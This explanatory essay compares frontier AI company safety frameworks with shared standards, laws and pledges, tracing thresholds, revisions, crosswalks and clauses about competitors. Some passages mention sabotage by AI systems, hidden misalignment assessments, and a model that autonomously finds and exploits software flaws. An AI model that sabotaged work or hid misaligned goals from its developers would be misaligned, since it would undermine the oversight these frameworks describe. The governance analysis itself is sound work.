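# Company AI safety frameworks and shared AI standards: how they differ and how to judge what each requires

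## Telling the kinds of document apart

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they will keep those models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments, standards bodies and groups of companies publish documents on the same subject that are meant for many firms. Both kinds use the same terms, such as thresholds, safeguards and evaluations, but what a firm has to do also depends heavily on who wrote the document, who can change it, and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

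Two promises about capability thresholds show the difference between a company framework and a shared standard. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around such thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what their models can do. The research organisation METR prints both passages under one heading in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), where a reader could mistake them for parts of the same document.

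In September 2025 Google DeepMind rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The old version gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while the new one refers only to "historical rates", with no number or dates. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of these company documents, nobody outside the company had to agree to the change, and the company's announcement described the definitions as sharpened. A signatory of the EU code also draws its own tiers, but it must meet conditions that it cannot remove by revising its framework. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above what the model can already do, and the firm must send each update of its framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

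### Five kinds of document

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers define the term by danger instead. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it for highly capable AI whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. A model that trails the leaders but could still pose such risks meets only the second definition. Small differences in wording can also change which models a framework covers. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file of its framework without changing the version number, and the new file omitted the words "match or" from the description of which models it covered. As Zhu points out, this excluded models that only equalled the best existing ones.

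Documents about frontier AI risk come in five main kinds.

A *statement of principles* sets out aims without specifying what anyone must do to meet them. For example, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 that called for secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments, as the headline of Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) suggests.

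A *company framework* is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual design as "if-then". If a model reaches a capability threshold, then the firm must decide whether its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. That decision requires a risk criterion, which is a level of risk stated in advance that the firm uses to accept or reject the risk it has assessed. Firms often count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. OpenAI, for example, compares a model's help in creating known biological and chemical threats with the help available from 2021 tools.

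A *joint pledge* is a set of promises that several firms make together and each then carries out in its own way.

A *shared standard* is a written set of requirements or practices meant for many firms, and no firm can change it alone. Some are consensus standards, which a recognised standards body drafts and approves under published voting rules. Others are codes of practice, detailed guides that are often written with regulators and that firms can follow to show they meet a law. International risk management standards have a mature vocabulary and decades of use in high-stakes sectors, but Ziosi and colleagues also find them abstract, slow to update and not designed for frontier AI. Company frameworks, by contrast, address frontier AI directly but often leave out the definition of risk or the reason for choosing a threshold.

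A *law* applies whether or not the firm agreed to it.

### Five questions to ask of any of them

Titles are a poor guide to which kind a document belongs to. "Framework" in particular turns up on nearly everything. Five questions work better:

1. Who wrote it?
2. Whom does it cover?
3. Who can change it?
4. Who checks compliance?
5. What follows a breach?

The third question is easy to skip, but it may be the most revealing one for company frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions in all. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it also means that "Anthropic's policy requires X" is only meaningful with a version number.

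In the fourth question, "checked" can mean very different things. An audit examines a firm's practices or claims against stated criteria. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that something meets a given standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the certifying body is competent and impartial. A firm can pass an audit without holding a certificate, and a certificate from an unaccredited body may be worth little.

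The table answers the five questions for one example of each kind. Two of the examples come from the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments issued a declaration and companies made a separate pledge.

| Document | Who wrote it | Whom it covers | Who can change it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (statement of principles) | Governments at the summit | The governments that joined it | Those governments together | Nobody in particular | Criticism |
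| Frontier Safety Framework (company framework) | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's own frontier models | Google DeepMind alone | Mainly the company; outsiders can read what it publishes | Criticism, plus penalties where a law makes the firm keep to its framework |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (joint pledge) | Published by the UK and South Korean governments with the companies | Twenty signatories | The parties together, though each firm may change how it meets the pledge | No appointed body; researchers keep public lists | Criticism |
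| EU code of practice, safety chapter (code of practice) | Drafters, over several rounds of outside comment; the European Commission published it | Signatories with the most advanced models on the EU market | No signatory alone | The AI Office | The firm must show compliance another way or face enforcement of the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (law) | The state legislature | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The legislature | State authorities | A civil penalty, if the attorney general sues |

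### What "binding" can mean

A company can be held to a promise in at least four ways, but news reports tend to sort these documents into just "binding" and "voluntary".

Reputation is the weakest form of enforcement, but it has some effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The best got a C+ and three failed. A bad grade carries no fine, so its effect depends on whether customers, staff, investors or politicians care.

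A contract makes a standard more binding without changing its text. If a bank writes a standard into its agreement to buy an AI service, a supplier that stops meeting the standard is in breach of contract, and the bank can sue.

Membership binds a firm to the rules of a body it has joined. A self-regulatory organisation, for example, is an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them, such as by fining or expelling them. How serious these penalties are for a firm depends on what it would lose by leaving.

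The last way to tell the documents apart is by their legal force, though here the categories overlap. Most standards are voluntary until a contract or statute requires them, and a statute can also reward a firm for following a standard without requiring it. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European standard, requested by the Commission, that gives detail to an EU law. A firm that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the firm meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives less protection. It describes itself as a guide for demonstrating compliance and says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, but a firm that declines must still meet the underlying legal duties. It can show compliance by other suitable methods, as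 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. This gives the company's own document legal force, but the company can still rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days of any material change. Whether a company framework is voluntary therefore depends on the company, the document and the date.

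### From the first frameworks to the White House accord

- In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR had introduced the idea earlier that year.
- In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its framework, and four days later sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments.
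- In February 2025 seven more developers published their first frameworks within fifteen days: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft), Cohere and Nvidia. The Seoul deadline, a summit in Paris, fell in the middle of that fortnight.
- In July 2025 the European Commission published the final code of practice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later.
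- In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Seven firms published safety frameworks within a fortnight in February 2025. Some might have done so anyway, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is fairly good evidence that a joint pledge with a deadline can influence firms, even without legal force.

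### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, are the joint pledge behind most company frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

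Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. Eight numbered commitments set out what the framework and the conduct behind it should include:

1. Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how the firm chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
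3. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds. These include security for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals a model needs in order to run it.
4. Set out what the firm will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go further only if the remaining risk stays below it.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
6. Keep to the first five commitments, with assigned roles, internal accountability and enough resources.
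7. Be publicly transparent about how the firm carries out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Trusted parties, including the home government, should still get more detail.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the firm's adherence to it, "if at all".

The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including testing models with staged attacks, protecting weights against insiders and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

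The fourth commitment is the most strongly worded. In extreme cases, the firms promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds. The second commitment weakens this promise by letting each firm set its own thresholds. Governments may give input, "as appropriate", but have no veto. The text also lets a firm's approach "evolve" if the firm explains why in public updates. A firm that raised a threshold and explained its reasons publicly could therefore plausibly claim to have kept the pledge.

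Publishing a framework is the only part an outsider can check in minutes. At the latest count, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, includes twelve published frameworks and names six signatories with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also puts the number without a framework at eight, including all three Chinese signatories. When Zhu collected the documents again in 2026, more than a year after the Paris deadline, the number of developers with a framework was still twelve.

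In November 2026, Zhipu, which now goes by Z.ai, and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It gives guidance on thresholds, safeguards and governance for models whose weights anyone can download. It reads as advice to all developers of such models, with an invitation to build on it, and not as a promise about what Z.ai will do before its own next release. It therefore differs in whom it covers from the document Zhipu promised in Seoul, and does not change the count.

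## Finding what the frameworks and principles have in common

Researchers began measuring the overlap among AI documents several years before the first company framework appeared. They mostly studied statements of principles from governments, companies and campaign groups. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard researcher who led one of the surveys, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to arrive "every other day". The same vocabulary kept recurring, and Fjeld wanted to know how similar the documents really were. The same question now applies to company frameworks. The earlier surveys cannot answer it, but they show that the answer depends heavily on who measures the overlap and how.

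### Surveys of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents on AI ethics released up to April 2019. They started with four web pages that listed such documents, searched Google for phrases like "ethical AI", and followed the references in the documents they found. Two researchers tagged the text and grouped related words into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6) were rare.

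Fjeld's team studied 36 documents and found fairness in all of them and privacy and accountability in 97%, according to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). Corrêa's team surveyed 200 documents from 37 countries, drawn from two public collections and web searches, and identified 17 groups of principles. The most common groups were much the same as before, with the addition of one for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appeared in 78% of the documents. Labour rights, sustainability and truthfulness were among the least mentioned.

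These percentages are not directly comparable because the categories differ. Corrêa and colleagues grouped documents that mentioned trustworthiness with those that mentioned safety. Jobin's team counted trust as a separate category, found it in only 28 documents, and put safety under avoiding harm. A wider category will nearly always show more agreement.

Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement on what the documents meant by each principle. In some documents, transparency meant that developers should disclose source code, while in others it meant they should disclose a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. In the larger survey, one document defined fairness as AI providing economic opportunities for all, and another defined it as AI not unjustly harming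 anyone, which a company could satisfy with a product that helped nobody.

A few rich countries dominate both of the larger samples. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of Jobin's 84 documents, and together with Germany they issued 102 of Corrêa's 200. Corrêa's team found 11 from China and only one from the whole of Africa, partly, it said, because it could read only five languages. Governments and private companies each wrote about a quarter of the documents. Government documents most often called for transparency, company documents for reliability, and those from civil society groups for fairness.

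The surveys contain little about severe risks. Only about 2% of the documents Corrêa surveyed dealt mainly with long-term dangers, and 98% contained guidance with no legal force. Checks on compliance were also scarce. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compares about twenty guidelines, of which 17 called for privacy protection and only 4 for certification of AI products.

Corrêa's survey appears to be the last large count of its kind. Nearly two-thirds of its documents date from 2017 to 2019, so it is best read as history. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a five-year update to Korea's list, describes how governments moved after 2020 from stating principles to giving detailed guidance on applying them.

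### The OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts

Three intergovernmental texts from this tradition are still in use, and they differ in how directly they address a company.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They apply to anyone who builds or operates an AI system. Under the principles, a company should give people enough information to challenge a decision that harms them, keep records that let others trace how a system works, and manage risks throughout the system's life. It should also be able to override or shut down a system that could cause undue harm. They contain no thresholds or specific tests, so two companies could follow them in very different ways.

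UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It mainly addresses governments, and most of it would affect a company indirectly, for example if a country made ethical impact assessments compulsory. A few provisions are more direct, such as the one against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is the closest of the three to a company framework. It lists eleven actions for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. These include testing models before and after release, with some of the testing done by independent outsiders, publishing what the models can and cannot do, securing their weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Since February 2025 companies have been able to report on how they apply the code through a questionnaire that the OECD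 runs and publishes. Reporting is voluntary, and companies describe their own practices. The code has no capability thresholds, which are the central feature of most company frameworks.

### Nine elements of company frameworks

For severe risks, the most useful comparison is METR's review of the twelve published company frameworks, which METR last updated on 9 December 2025. METR checked the frameworks for nine elements. The table compares the December counts with those from the March 2025 edition.

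| Element | What it means in practice | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need new safeguards | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | It protects model weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | It limits misuse of a released model, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests | 11 | 12 |
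| Halting deployment | It holds back a model if the safeguards are inadequate | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | It stops further work on a model if the safeguards are inadequate | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | It tests what the model can do at its strongest, for example with extra tools and fewer refusals | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | It states when or how often it will test | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | It gives particular people or bodies the job of overseeing the framework | 10 | 12 |
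| Updates | It expects to revise the framework | 12 | 12 |

These counts are a snapshot, and Anthropic, for one, has since replaced the version that METR read.

New commitments from companies do not explain every rise in the numbers. METR counted Cohere under deployment safeguards in December but not in March, even though the Cohere framework it quoted in December was still labeled the "first published version". METR most likely read the same text more generously the second time. The companies counted can also change while the total stays the same. METR counted nine companies with a clause on the timing of evaluations in both editions, but Meta had joined the list and xAI had dropped off it.

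The choice of elements also affects what a comparison finds. METR drew up its list in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then checked whether nine later frameworks had the same elements. This method is good for showing how far the later frameworks followed the first three, but it would miss any element that only the later ones share.

METR also lists the dangers that each framework covers. Eleven of the twelve name chemical or biological weapons in some form. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Only six list the automation of AI research as a separate danger. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that the EU code requires every signatory to assess,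 even if the signatory's own framework omits it.

### How to make a crosswalk, and how it can mislead

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of two documents. A company might use one to find out how much of a new standard it already meets, and a regulator might use one to see what a company's framework leaves out.

To make a comparison table, a reviewer takes a dated version of each document and splits it into single duties, since one sentence often contains several. The reviewer lists one document's duties down the side and, beside each, copies the exact words of the closest duty in the other document, including whether the company "will", "should" or "may" do something. The reviewer then marks each match as full, partial or missing, and repeats the process in the other direction, because a duty that appears only in the second document has no row in the first table.

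Problems with a crosswalk usually start when someone shortens its entries. A crosswalk of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the EU code and California's SB 53 could have a row called "testing" with a tick in every column, but the fuller version below shows differences that the ticks would hide.

| Question about testing | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
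| When? | Before releasing any frontier model, and for some internal uses | Lighter tests at set points, and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market | Whenever the company's own framework requires, with a summary published by the time of release |
| By whom? | OpenAI, plus outsiders if it decides a release warrants them and they are available | The company, plus independent evaluators unless an exception applies | Whomever the company chooses, but it must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
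| What follows a bad result? | OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk | The company may proceed only once it has determined that the risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's own framework prescribes |

A large developer that used no outside testers could satisfy SB 53 on this point by disclosing this, provided its own framework did not promise outside testing. But under the EU code, it would need to show that an exception applied.

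Requirements with the same time interval can also differ in substance. Anthropic's version 2.2, Microsoft's framework and the EU code all contain a six-month interval for keeping assessments current. At Anthropic, six months of accumulated improvements to a model triggered a comprehensive assessment. Microsoft promises a preliminary check at least every six months, with deeper testing only if the check finds frontier capabilities. The EU code requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A crosswalk that recorded only "every six months" would make these duties look the same.

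Companies can also satisfy a testing clause without doing much testing. G42 runs preliminary evaluations on its own models. It presumes that a model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save effort, but G42's result then depends on how well someone else tested a different model.

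### Real consensus or vague wording?

The evidence of consensus is strongest on which dangers matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes agreement emerging around three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Every member's framework covers at least two of these, but two companies could meet that standard with only one danger in common. The Forum also argues that governments everywhere generally recognise these threats, whereas views of other AI risks may vary with culture.

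The details of the weapons thresholds support the Forum's case better than its own count does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon each set a threshold for roughly the same event, someone without expert training making a dangerous weapon with a model's help. Vague wording alone is unlikely to explain such a specific match. The EU code and SB 53 also cover weapons of this kind.

Some of the overlap exists because the Seoul commitments had already specified what signatories should include. Thresholds and safeguards in a signatory's framework therefore show that the company followed the commitments, but they are weaker evidence that it reached the same conclusions independently.

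METR's counts support the argument that the overlap is mostly vague wording. All twelve frameworks include accountability and updates, which a company can provide by putting someone in charge and promising to revise the document. Only seven include full elicitation, which takes more work and can produce unwelcome results. Weight security is a partial exception, because eleven frameworks include it even though it is expensive. But companies have a commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing their models, whatever they think about severe risks.

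One way to test for vagueness is to replace the name of an element with a specific action and count the companies again. METR lists eight companies under halting development. In the passages it quotes, six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) state outright that they will pause or halt development under some condition. Google DeepMind's passage gives examples of when a risk would be acceptable for further development, so the reader has to infer what happens otherwise. Nvidia's mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't explain when a pause would be necessary.

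Even the six differ on what would make them stop. G42 would pause if it could not secure a model to the level its framework requires. Meta would stop if a model uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack and it could not reduce the risk. A poorly secured model without that ability could therefore halt work at G42 but not at Meta.

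## Reading a company's own framework

A reader has to consult a company's framework itself to learn who makes each decision and how much discretion the wording gives that person, because METR's counts do not show either. The reader should first check that the document is the current version.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but on 1 September it still directed readers to the April 2025 text. The Google DeepMind and Meta versions below are the ones METR reviewed in December 2025.

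| Document | Version and date | How it sorts dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Four thresholds: help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels in three risk categories |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
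| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research, and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | February 2025, file replaced in March | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack |

OpenAI has two documents with different purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's statute and the EU code. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which the EU code covers, while the Preparedness Framework does not track manipulation. Anthropic also deals with its legal duties in a separate document.

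### Following one model through OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's assessment of the cyberattack risk from a model called Astra, in the summer of 2026, shows the steps in order. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three risk categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. For each category, OpenAI works out how a model could lead to severe harm, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the analysis.

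Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It is Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave a lot to judgment. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

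OpenAI first said that Astra might reach Critical, and after further evaluations it concluded on 1 September that the model did. It had never given a model this rating before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The timing of such a finding matters because the extra duties during development depend on the finding, and OpenAI decides when the evidence for it is strong enough.

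Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said version 2 had "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the safeguard sections generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Astra gives some support to both sides. According to Constantin, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, which is substantial. But nobody could have predicted from "sufficiently minimize" that OpenAI would do this much, and the phrase doesn't show whether it will do as much next time.

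OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on release. It relies on staff to assess the risks, and outsiders may not know who those staff are. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The last step is publication, and here too OpenAI wrote the account of its own findings and safeguards.

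### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more detail about who does what. The table covers the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Step | Who decides | Where the wording leaves room |
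|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | The board, when it approves the policy | Evaluations cover only AI research "for now", although the threshold also mentions energy, robotics and weapons |
| Set the threshold | The board, in the same way | Anthropic reaches it "if we determine" that it has |
| Run the tests | Internal experts | Outsiders take part "as appropriate" |
| Choose safeguards | Anthropic, partly through a public list of goals | The goals are "not hard commitments" |
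| Decide whether to proceed | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate |
| Publish the result | Anthropic | Reasons for removing material "include but are not limited to" four that it lists |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Normally, the officer and the chief executive approve a risk assessment before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if marginal risk plays a major role in it, for example if Anthropic argues that other companies' models already pose much of the danger.

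The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the trust, so the trust can object but has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the changes. This makes revisions easy to trace, but it doesn't guarantee outsiders any time to comment beforehand.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In earlier versions, each AI Safety Level (ASL) was a set of safeguards, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next higher set. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but it had exceptions. Under version 2.2, if the company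 could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

The fullest outside account of the rewrite is by Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group in London. The main changes were:

- Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause.
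- It separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in the first group. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which the old policy had required for more capable models, became a recommendation.
- It merged two thresholds for automated research into one. The lower of the two had applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.
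- It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, and gave no reason. It added sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily.
- It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals.

A model like Astra, which is at the top of OpenAI's scale for cyberattacks, would not cross any cyber threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic's old policy also had no formal category for cyber operations, but it listed them as a capability under "active assessment".

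Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length.

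The company's record suggests that the second problem was real. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic then removed that threshold in the rewrite. However, it had not relied on the judgment alone, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

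Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first, mainly about the loss of the pause commitment. A company that broke such a promise would face scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but one that admits to high risk in a Risk Report and justifies release anyway is unlikely to get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their frameworks without becoming more transparent in return, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

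They later became more positive about the change, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and they thought being honest about constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company was unlikely to honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. This is a reasonable defence of the change, but it doesn't answer their own point about reputation, because a company that might break a promise would still damage its reputation by doing so.

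The Roadmap has produced at least one result that is specific enough to check. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, by Anthropic's own assessment, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

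### Later revisions and the November threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if no commitment requires one. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 reduced the staff who must receive a completely unredacted Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It also required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions.

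The threshold for automated research was the hardest to define. Version 3.0 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant faster progress overall or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified that it meant faster progress overall. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been much slower without it.

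Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment as a series of claims with stated confidence. For example, it calls severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It also lists ways the case could be wrong. METR had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

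Five days later Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and on how fast its work was advancing, not on evidence from the models it already had. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold before any particular model does. Someone who read only the system card would not have learned that the company had met it.

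Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plan at that level includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. On 30 November it nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent voluntary actions as steps it hopes "to formalize over time". Version 3.4 predates the pause and sets no conditions for ending it.

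### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because of what a rival does. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six companies referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

When OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and say publicly that it is lowering them. Its safeguards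 must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The other clauses are looser. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which could include competitors' models. Meta considers a model critical only if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

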